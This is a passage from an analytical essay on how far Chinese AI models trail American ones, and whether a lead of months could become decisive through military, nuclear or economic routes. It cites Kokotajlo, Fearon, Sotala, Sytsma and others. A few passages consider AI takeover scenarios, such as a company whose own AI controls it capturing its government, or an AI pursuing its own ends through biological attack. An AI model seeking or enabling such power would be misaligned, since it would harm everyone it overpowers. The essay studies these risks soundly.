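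AISI found that the lag in hacking ability fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, but this finding is ambiguous. AISI also describes rapid improvement among the leading models over the same period, so the lag may have shortened partly because those models were improving faster.

Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points for open-weight models, with a likely range of 7 to 11. At 15 points a year, 8 points is a little more than six months of progress, which is closer to Epoch AI's stricter estimate of six months than to its widely quoted estimate of four.

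### How far behind Chinese developers are

Epoch AI also found that the best Chinese models were an average of seven months behind the best American ones from 2023 to about the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four to fourteen months and was longest for GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024.

More recent estimates are similar. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half. The two may well draw on the same test results, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent estimates would be.

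The sharpest disagreement is over DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) tested it in April and found it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The two estimates differ mostly because they relied on different tests. On a mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI combined nine benchmarks using a method much like Epoch AI's, and the resulting gap implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly twelve times V4 Pro's.

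CAISI's figure is probably closer to the truth for difficult work, because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish. However, CAISI is an American agency and might be inclined to find an American lead. DeepSeek's figure may be fair for the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks it chose.

Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate for June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 percent and also called it a record low. But the legal scholar Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) had already cited a fall from 9 percent to 2 percent over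 thirteen months. Abiri's 2 percent is lower than both later "records", so these figures can't form a single series.

The gap between the same two models can look large or small depending on the index. On the current Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, or 28 percent less, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from late 2026. The engineer Sebastian Raschka tracks models on an older index from the same company, which he keeps fixed so that scores remain comparable over time. On that index, the scores in early December were 368 and 337, a difference of 8 percent, according to a Japanese news summary, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its current index and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one of how often a model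 makes things up.

In Raschka's data, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model released only 64 days earlier. But Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers are making their models harder to copy. The table lists this nine-month projection beside the main measurements.

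| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
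| HeadTopics | Kimi K3.1 Pro, older general index, late 2026 | about 2 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese models, projection from late 2026 | up to 9 months |

Some of the remaining spread comes from how companies release models. A follower's new model usually falls between two of the leader's, so the lag depends on which one the analyst counts from. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, therefore reports low and high figures for the current gap, along with an estimate based on the long-run trend. The trend smooths out the effects of release timing, but it would also hide a sudden real change, such as a follower catching up quickly.

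The best-supported range for the lead on broad tests in 2026 is six to eight months. The shorter estimates mostly rely on public benchmarks or generous definitions of catching up, and the longest is a guess about the future.

### Unreleased and restricted models

All of these lags run from one public appearance to another, but a company can use a model internally long before releasing it. OpenAI's o3 gives a rough idea of the delay. OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. OpenAI must have used some version of o3 internally before the announcement, so it had the model at least 117 days before customers did, although the released version may have been different.

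A delay of almost four months is about as long as Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag. If a leader holds each model back for four months and its rival releases its models immediately, a public lag of six months means a real lag of ten. If both hold their models back equally long, the public figure is right. Nobody outside the companies knows which case is closer to the truth, and one interval from 2024 is weak evidence of what companies do in 2026. Epoch AI warns that leading companies sometimes withhold their best models for safety, business or competitive reasons. Its May 2026 data include a Google DeepMind mathematics system that is marked as unreleased and has no index score.

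Longer delays before release could make public comparisons even more misleading. ChinaTalk expects that if American companies tested their models for longer, Chinese developers would have less recent work to learn from, and the true gap would hold steady or even widen. But a comparison of released models could show it shrinking.

A company can also give a model to selected partners first. Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their software before the model's public release. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Mythos may not have caused the whole increase, but the timing suggests that a restricted model can have large effects while most people cannot use it.

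Even models that everyone can test may look closer than they are, because a test that both sides nearly solve can't show the full gap between them. The mathematics contest in CAISI's comparison had almost reached this point. Index makers respond by adding harder tests, but until they do, a leader that has improved a lot may gain only a point or two.

Test scores also don't measure how quickly anyone puts a model to use. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, the American army researcher Kyle Dotterrer argues that rivals now reproduce AI advances within months or even weeks, so military advantage depends on computing power, skilled people and speed of adoption. The US Defense Department has ordered its services to adopt commercial models within 30 days of release. If they took a year, a six-month lead in model quality might give them no military advantage, because a rival that adopted models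 faster could field an equally good system first.

### Whether quick turnover means lasting parity

Abiri argues against abandoning safety rules for the sake of a lead. He says AI capabilities spread so fast that an advantage disappears within months, so abandoning the rules would permanently sacrifice safety for temporary speed. If capabilities do spread that fast, rivals will probably stay roughly level, because whoever pulls ahead will soon be overtaken.

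The record supports part of this. Since GPT-4, no model has led Epoch AI's index for even four months, and China has usually matched any given American model within a year. But most of the quick turnover has been among American companies. The general lead has hardly changed hands between the United States and China, although Chinese models have come first in particular rankings, such as one for coding. The researcher Zilan Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, even while commentators described China as catching up. The United States has kept a modest lead for more than three years by repeatedly producing a new advance before China matched the previous one.

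Whether there has been parity so far depends on which rivals matter. The leading AI companies have been close to parity since early 2024, while among governments the United States has kept a small lead, which has not so far given it power over China.

A more serious doubt is whether this record is any guide once AI systems do most AI research, because the leader's research may then speed up before the follower's does. An invented example shows why the lag in months might give no warning of this. Two rivals each gain 15 points a year, and the follower is six months, or 7.5 points, behind. The leader then automates its research and gains 60 points a year. The follower does the same six months later. By then the leader has gained 30 points and the follower 7.5, so the gap has grown from 7.5 points to 30. The lag is still six months, because the follower has only just reached the level at which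 the leader automated.

This does not show that the leader would pull away, since the follower might copy the leader's improvements or automate sooner than the example assumes. There is also some evidence that the leader would not. When progress on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in speed in 2024, leads became shorter because the new methods soon spread to several companies. However, people made and spread those discoveries, and a company could have kept them to itself more easily if its own AI systems had made them.

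Computing power may also matter more in the future than it has so far. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet leads by only about six and a half months. The lead is this small partly because China copies American work. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow that work so closely. If AI systems did the research, each country's computing power would limit how many of them it could run, so the United States could run far more than China.

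## How large an AI lead would be decisive

In 2026 American AI models were roughly six to eight months ahead of Chinese ones on broad tests. In most earlier technology races, a head start that short did little to change who held power. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that AI could be different, because a country needs a shorter lead for a decisive advantage when technology advances faster.

### The thirty-year lead

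Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more, even when he accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. People who accept this forecast often expect no single project to get far ahead, because many projects would advance gradually while trading with and copying one another.

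Kokotajlo began by comparing armed forces from different dates, using the Elo rating system from chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about nine games in ten. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state was at least 400 points stronger than the whole world of thirty years earlier. For example, he thought that if all of 1939 Germany had been moved to 1910, it would probably have defeated everyone else combined. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter pilot facing aircraft thirty years older would be limited mainly by ammunition. A thirty-year lead would therefore have been enough to take over the world in the industrial era, but probably not in much of earlier history, when technology changed more slowly.

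If progress runs 10 times faster than in the industrial era, three years bring as much change as thirty did then. At 100 times faster, the same change takes a little under four months. By this reckoning, an eight-month lead becomes decisive once progress runs 45 times faster, and a six-month lead once it runs 60 times faster.

Technology companies often lead their rivals by 0.3 to 3 years. But a leader would have to stay that far ahead for several years while everything sped up, and Kokotajlo gave two reasons to think it could. Leaks and spying would not become 10 or 100 times faster, since the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of organisations. The leader could also afford to keep its discoveries to itself. When he wrote, DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company, Alphabet, kept funding it. Britain failed to stop its early industrial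 technology from leaving the country, but it is much harder to keep technology inside a whole economy than inside one company.

In his sketch, the leader starts a year ahead, and leaks cut the lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but his multipliers give 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would then be decisive only near the fast end of Christiano's range.

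Followers could also pool their research against the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would be another project that might gain a decisive advantage.

His comparison with 1910 also has a weakness he did not discuss. Germany would arrive with its tanks and aircraft already built and its crews trained, but a company that pulls ahead in AI would still have to turn its better software, and perhaps better designs, into something that can defeat an army.

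### Why the lead shrinks too

Kokotajlo later found that he had confused a lead counted in private ideas with a lead counted in calendar time in his case for a lasting lead, a serious mistake that his critics had missed. He explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he advised against choosing the original essay for a retrospective collection. ("Soft takeoff" is his name for the gradual acceleration that Christiano expects, and DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage.)

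Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 10 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If progress then speeds up until the follower gains 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas put the leader only 0.3 years ahead. It would need 300 to remain three years ahead.

Faster progress therefore shortens both the lead that the leader has and the lead it needs. In this example, the leader needed a thirty-year lead and had three years. After the acceleration, it needs three years and has 0.3, so it still has only a tenth of the lead it needs. Kokotajlo concluded that holding a three-year lead throughout the acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

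The result would be different if both projects did all their own research and kept it secret. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. A leader in this position would keep its three-year lead while the lead needed for a decisive advantage shrank, so it could eventually gain that advantage without its lead growing beyond three years.

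In practice, projects learn a great deal from public research. Kokotajlo imagines a leader that produces 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90 percent from public discoveries. Public research then speeds up both the leader and its rivals. The leader's lead in ideas grows slightly, but its rivals need much less time to reach its current position.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the share of progress the leader makes itself. The leader starts with 30 private ideas and gains 100 ideas a year. It discovers some of these itself and keeps them secret, and the rest are public. To favor the leader as much as possible, suppose the follower discovers nothing and relies entirely on public ideas.

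| Share of its new ideas that the leader makes and hides | Lead after three years, in ideas | Lead after three years, in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 60 | 8 months |
| 30 percent | 120 | 21 months |
| 50 percent | 180 | 43 months |

Before progress sped up, the leader was 36 months ahead. Its lead in ideas grows in every row, but its lead in time grows only when half of its progress comes from its own private discoveries. If the follower made as many private discoveries as the leader, the lead would stay at 30 ideas, or 3.6 months, whatever the share. First place among American AI companies has changed often since 2024, which suggests that none of them has yet made and hidden a large enough share of the field's progress to pull away.

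A commenter on the review asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo thought it might, and called his own model "a bit janky". If the lead in ideas is what matters, fast progress favours a leader that produces much of it in secret. In the same example, if domination takes a lead of 300 ideas, a leader with a 30 percent share would need nine years at 100 ideas a year, but less than one year at 1,000.

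Kokotajlo still thinks that if a single company did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of an acceleration lasting several years, it would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. He doesn't show how he arrived at 30 percent. He also still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough if the leader could keep it, and that leads of this length are fairly common, though he says he has not investigated either claim in detail. He is no longer confident that the lead would last. He still thinks that slow-moving spies and leaks make a decisive advantage more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, but he is unsure whether that outweighs the automatic shrinking of the lead.

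### Companies and countries

Christiano agreed with more of this than Kokotajlo had expected. In remarks quoted by Kokotajlo, Christiano accepts that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubts that anything as small as a company could do it.

Copying within a country supports Christiano's distinction. When one American company copies another, the copied company loses some of its lead, but the United States loses none. A country therefore makes a larger share of its own progress than any company inside it does. However, this helps the country only if foreigners can't copy the same work, and Chinese developers have so far learned a great deal from American research.

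Kokotajlo replied that a company might capture its government instead of having to fight it, through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", all made more effective by AI. He usually imagines that the company's own AI systems already control it. The idea isn't far-fetched, since small groups have often gained control of large institutions. A company that succeeded could use a whole country's research and armed forces, but it would also face that country's foreign rivals, some of which have nuclear weapons.

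### From better AI to usable power

Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that an AI acting for its own ends could gain a decisive advantage from a small edge in one crucial field, if attack is easier than defence there. His example is biological warfare, where a disease may cost far less to produce than to contain. The argument applies better to destruction than to control, because an attacker has to preserve whatever it needs from its target. An AI that depended on human-run power stations would gain nothing by destroying the society that ran them, and a government that wants to rule a rival's people needs subtler methods than an AI that doesn't care whether they survive.

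Most other routes to power require factories and armies. James Fearon, a political scientist, stresses the resulting delays in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Even if an AI system worked out how to make swarms of drones fight brilliantly, people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of production details, and then train armed forces to use the drones. These people would also have conflicting interests, which a clever design does not remove.

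Cyber operations require the least physical construction, and a leader could spend years preparing one without its rival noticing. The American government discovered only in 2023 that Chinese hackers, in an operation called Volt Typhoon, had long had access to critical American infrastructure. The engineer Eric Drexler uses the case in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* to show how little each side knows about which systems the other has already broken into.

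The difficulty is making the damage last. Fearon expects a rival to restore disabled communications, so the attacker would have to follow up quickly by destroying the rival's forces or toppling its government. Damage to weapons could last longer. He also thinks commanders would be more cautious if they suspected that an enemy had penetrated their systems, because they couldn't be sure that any complicated operation would work. A one-sided advantage would be much more dangerous. A country whose AI removed every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a short time.

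New conventional weapons take longer. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics has so far advanced slowly. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much AI would shorten the work. Past programmes took years, even for countries that already knew what to build. A smaller improvement could still give the leader a worthwhile gain. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon expects early users of AI on the battlefield to make gains of that size.

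An economic advantage would take even longer to build. A country trying to outgrow its rivals would need new power stations, mines and factories as well as software, and its rivals would see the construction. Wealth also gives a country little control over a nuclear state. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over anything that Russia considers vital.

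Political influence is the hardest route to put a time on because it requires hardly any construction. A leader would need AI systems that could reliably change what officials or voters do, and it might have to wait for elections or appointments before gaining power from this. Fearon thinks AI is likely to help small groups spread distrust, which could leave a rival government less able to act, but paralysing a government is much easier than controlling it. He concedes that most of his arguments for stability would fail if AI could control minds on a large scale, and adds that nuclear weapons might then not be among the five worst problems.

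### The obstacle of nuclear retaliation

The strongest reason to doubt that any of these routes would lead quickly to domination is that the countries most likely to compete over AI have nuclear weapons. For example, a thirty-year lead in technology isn't enough for the United States to conquer North Korea, even though North Korea has only 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy by comparison. In Fearon's view, North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority hasn't persuaded it to give them up.

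To protect itself in this way, a state needs a *second-strike capability*, meaning that it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. In the interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three ways AI might help an attacker overcome that capability. The attacker could find and destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons, disable the networks its leaders use to give orders, or intercept any missiles that survive the attack.

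Submarines are usually the hardest weapons to find. They move quietly through tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, and radar barely penetrates seawater. AI could combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor, but the defender could respond by jamming or by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Missile launchers that travel by road look more vulnerable, because AI is good at picking out vehicles in huge numbers of satellite images. Even so, a defender could use decoys or string netting over the roads, as Lalwani notes, and neither requires advanced AI.

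The attacker would also need almost complete success. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 percent, and a single survivor may carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker would have to destroy any land-based missiles and bombers at the same moment.

A government could test a missile or a sensor separately, but it could not rehearse the whole of such an attack on its real target. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably calculate the odds of success, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to work together and, without a rehearsal, nobody would have data on how they do. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. To order the attack, the president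 would have to believe this and risk losing American cities if it were wrong.

One side has at times become easier to attack. From the 1960s to the 1980s the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could create similar periods of vulnerability. But an attacker that can find submarines still has to deal with the nuclear forces on land, and the American advantage at sea never led to an attack.

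Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that a leader would need a very large lead, gained very quickly, to get around a rival's nuclear weapons, and they doubt that anyone could build one. If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, as some researchers believe, the leader has to work harder for each further step than the follower does to catch up. Theft could also cancel a lead at any time. On a common five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the most determined attacks by the best-equipped states, people generally place AI companies at level two or three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think reaching level four or five would take much more than a few months of quick fixes.

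They also argue that an intelligence explosion might not help the leader, because people who rush through it are more likely to lose control of their AI. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it gives little reason to expect parity, because parity would also end if the AI itself gained the power to override everyone.

### Could cheaper weapons defeat the deterrent?

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, rather than physics, has protected nuclear forces, and that AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. In his missile defence example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender loses any spending contest. If AI reduces the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for each missile, the rival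 loses instead. The leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with satellites and underwater drones to track submarines.

The spending figures Pimpale gives for two American rocket companies support a smaller saving. Research, development and administration account for about half of spending at one company and about 70 percent at the other. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To cut its costs tenfold, a company would also need much cheaper parts and production. Pimpale thinks this is possible because research and testing make up much of the price of parts too. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand. But a tenfold cut would still require similar reductions at many suppliers.

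Timing is a bigger problem for his argument, because he assumes that the rival's costs stay the same while the leader builds. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a suitable radar network in 2028, and the whole programme he describes would run into the 2030s. A follower eight months behind in AI would start making the same savings eight months later. Cheaper weapons could give the leader a decisive advantage only if its lead in AI lasted for years, or if the follower had the same AI but lacked the industry to use it.

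The lead required for a decisive advantage depends heavily on how the leader pursues it. A country that has to build new satellites, interceptors and drones before it can disarm a nuclear rival probably needs to stay ahead for several years. A lead of six to eight months could be enough only with developments that are possible but have not yet happened: the leader finding a way to win mainly with software, or AI cutting construction time from years to months.

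Winter-Levy makes much the same point, describing a contest between how fast a leader turns AI into an advantage and how fast its rival adapts. The rival can watch big construction projects, which gives it time to adapt. But it might get no warning if the leader used AI to better interpret the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects. Even after a sudden breakthrough, though, the leader's armed forces would need time to test the system, change their plans and rehearse thousands of steps without alarming the other side.

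### Partial advantage and mistaken confidence

The leading country might get much of what it wanted without attacking. Pimpale argues that a country able to disarm its rivals could threaten to win almost any war, and so would have enormous bargaining power even if it never used a nuclear weapon. More accurate missiles might make the threat more credible. He estimates that an attack with smaller warheads and little fallout might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, so the country's leaders might have fewer scruples about ordering one.

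How well such a threat would work depends on what the leader demanded. Fearon likens a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid the side with better weapons. A leader with a partial advantage might therefore win concessions over trade or a distant territory, but a rival government asked to give up power would have strong reason to keep bidding. Superior technology doesn't guarantee obedience even from a country without nuclear weapons. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars.

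All of this assumes that governments judge their chances correctly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that they would. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, and existing tests of it are imprecise. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its systems. Two governments could then go to war, each expecting to win.

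Fearon doubts that a government would launch a planned surprise attack on the belief that its odds have improved. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that a state might attack because it believes its rival will soon be able to disarm it, even if the rival could never do so.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a follower might nonetheless hold back. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction, sabotage might not work, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war. But in the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war rather than let the balance of power shift. They think a state might do so again if it saw its rival's AI improving explosively.

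They are also less willing than Fearon to set limits on what such an AI could do. They suggest that humans trying to judge whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas trying to work out how people might defeat them. Fearon answers that if we imagine any ability that physics allows, the only rational policy would be to try to destroy all such AI research at once, and racing to build one first would make little sense. He names some limits that should hold for any intelligence. For example, if a general picks a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the result in advance.

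An AI may well find a weapon that nobody has thought of, so nuclear deterrence can't guarantee that parity will last. But a government that is a few months ahead today can't count on discovering such a weapon, or on finishing it before its rival catches up. Drexler thinks this uncertainty helps to keep the peace, because nobody can be sure of winning. If one side did become sure, its rival might notice and conclude that it had to act at once, possibly with nuclear weapons. The leader could then be attacked when it was close to a decisive advantage but did not yet have one.

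## Growth models of whether a lead fades or compounds

A lead of six to eight months in AI is probably too short to disarm a nuclear rival, but it could grow. If better AI makes a country richer, and the extra wealth pays for still better AI, a small advantage might become enormous without any fighting. In his RAND report on decisive economic advantage, Sytsma models this process with two economies, a leader and a follower, both of which have AI able to do any human job. He tracks four gaps between them:

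- The *technology gap* is how much more productive the leader's AI and other methods are.
- The *deployment gap* is how much more widely the leader uses AI.
- The *hardware gap* is how much more computing capacity the leader has, including data centres and the power to run them.
- The *capital gap* is how much more ordinary machinery and how many more buildings the leader has per person.

Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. Zero means equality, 0.25 means the leader is 28 percent ahead, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the deployment gap.

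### Three ways for a lead to compound

Once the leader's initial head start has ended, and as long as hardware is plentiful, two equations govern the technology gap *x* and the deployment gap *z*:

yearly change in *x* = λx·*x* + β·*z*

yearly change in *z* = ρ·*x* + λz·*z*

The most important parameter is λx, the technology feedback. It is negative if the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away. At −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves every five years. It is positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research enough that the gap compounds, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. The other parameters measure how much a country learns from using AI (β), how much better technology encourages wider use (ρ), and how quickly the follower catches up in deployment (λz, which is always negative).

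A positive λx is enough to make a lead compound. If we ignore deployment, the income gap equals the technology gap, and a log gap that starts at 0.25 grows to 0.25 × e^(λx·*t*) after *t* years.

| Technology feedback per year | Leader's income relative to the follower's after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Time to a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | 1.13 times | 1.06 times | 1.02 times | never |
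| 0.1 | 1.5 times | 2 times | 6.3 times | 29 years |
| 0.2 | 2 times | 6.3 times | over 100 times | 15 years |
| 0.5 | 21 times | over 100 times | over 100 times | 6 years |

With a feedback of 0.1, the leader has only twice the follower's income after ten years. The income gap between the United States and many of its current rivals is larger than that, so an observer could easily mistake the first decade of this process for parity.

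A lead can also compound when λx is negative. Suppose the technology gap is 1. It adds ρ a year to the deployment gap, while the follower closes a fixed share of that gap each year, so the deployment gap settles at ρ divided by the size of λz. A deployment gap of that size adds βρ/|λz| a year to the technology gap. If this is more than the follower regains by copying, which is |λx| a year, the technology gap grows. Multiplying both sides by |λz| gives Sytsma's condition:

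βρ > λxλz

The lead compounds if technology and deployment strengthen each other more than the follower's catching up weakens them. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. The condition determines whether a lead grows, but not how fast. For example, if λx is −0.15 and λz is −0.2, their product is 0.03. If β and ρ are both 0.2, their product is 0.04, which is enough for the lead to compound, but the log gap takes about 26 years to double.

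The remaining route applies when a shortage of hardware limits how much AI each side can use. The leader spends part of its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it use more AI, learn more from that use and earn more income. If μ is how strongly an income gap raises investment in hardware, and λh is how quickly the hardware gap would otherwise close, the lead compounds when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

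If λx is −0.15, λh is −0.2 and μ is 0.05, β has to exceed 0.45. A hardware shortage slows the leader at first, but it can later protect the lead, because the poorer side can't afford to build as much. Slow investment in ordinary capital matters less. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but can't make a compounding lead fade.

### What the simulations found

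Nobody knows the right values for most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and let investment respond either quickly or slowly. He then counted how many runs reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years. To open that gap from equal incomes, the leader's economy has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

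| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead compounds but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | slow | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

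The lead fades in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start. A longer head start mainly makes the outcome more extreme in the runs where the lead compounds. This is a reason to focus less on exactly how many months ahead American AI is, and more on whether the forces behind that lead are getting stronger or weaker.

The runs in the middle column matter most for the question of parity. Sytsma classes them as cases of decisive economic advantage because the gap is growing, but the leader's income in these runs averages only 1.3 times the follower's at year 20, which most people would call parity. If we add them to the runs in which the lead fades, about half of all runs end with two economies of broadly similar size. In the rest, the larger economy is at least 100 times the size of the smaller.

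Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had self-reinforcing AI progress, meaning a positive λx. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the others, and the flywheel alone drove the remaining two. In his summary of the report, Sytsma gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

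These shares depend most on the range Sytsma chose for λx and are not probabilities. He drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 runs, or five-eighths of the total, should have had a positive value. Roughly 78 percent of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only about 5 percent of the 1,500 or so runs with a negative λx. Someone who puts the chance of a positive λx at one in five should expect a 100-fold gap in about 20 percent of runs, instead of half. That figure also depends on the ranges for β and ρ, which Sytsma set at 0 to 1 because no evidence exists to narrow them.

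The upper limit of 0.50 for λx also rests on a doubtful step. Sytsma starts with an estimate that better software doubles the effective computing power of AI every six months. He supposes that automated research would make this progress four times as fast for the leader, that half of the extra progress would matter for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage would survive copying. This gives about 0.53 a year, which he rounds down. But this figure is a constant yearly increase in the log gap, while the model multiplies λx by the gap. The two match only when the log gap is 1, which means the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. The model makes smaller gaps grow more slowly than the estimate implies and larger gaps grow faster.

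Sytsma also acknowledges that if the follower found it easier to catch up the further it fell behind, because it would have more to copy, the gap would become very large but would not grow without limit. Even a 100-fold income gap would not automatically give the richer country a decisive strategic advantage, because a poor country with nuclear weapons can still deter a rich one.

### Whether the follower can stop it

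Sytsma also tested two policies a follower might adopt once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips, materials and infrastructure to slow both its research and its use of AI. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, so the leader has less experience to learn from.

When progress was not self-reinforcing, denial prevented a 100-fold gap within 20 years in 30 percent of cases in its weak form, 68 percent in its medium form and 93 percent in its strong form. When progress was self-reinforcing, even strong denial succeeded in only 12 percent of cases and otherwise delayed the gap by little more than a year. Containment did much worse, and its strongest form succeeded in only 19 percent of cases without self-reinforcing progress and under 1 percent with it.

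Denial does poorly against self-reinforcing progress partly because of how Sytsma defined it. Medium denial lowers λx by only 0.04, which is too little to make a feedback of 0.3 negative. An actual blockade might do much more, or much less if the leader has enough stockpiles and domestic factories. Sytsma also leaves out retaliation and alliances, and a follower may not control anything the leader needs.

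Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This is clearest when progress is self-reinforcing. In that case, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it began early enough. In the other cases, strong denial worked almost as well when it began somewhat later, and it succeeded three times as often as weak denial that began at the same point. A follower that can't tell which kind of race it is in therefore has good reason to act early, but it may be reacting to a lead that would have faded anyway.

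### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Tom Davidson makes a simpler argument in his Forethought essay on this question. If all economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But once AI and robots can do all human work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Davidson therefore expects growth to keep accelerating, though he notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

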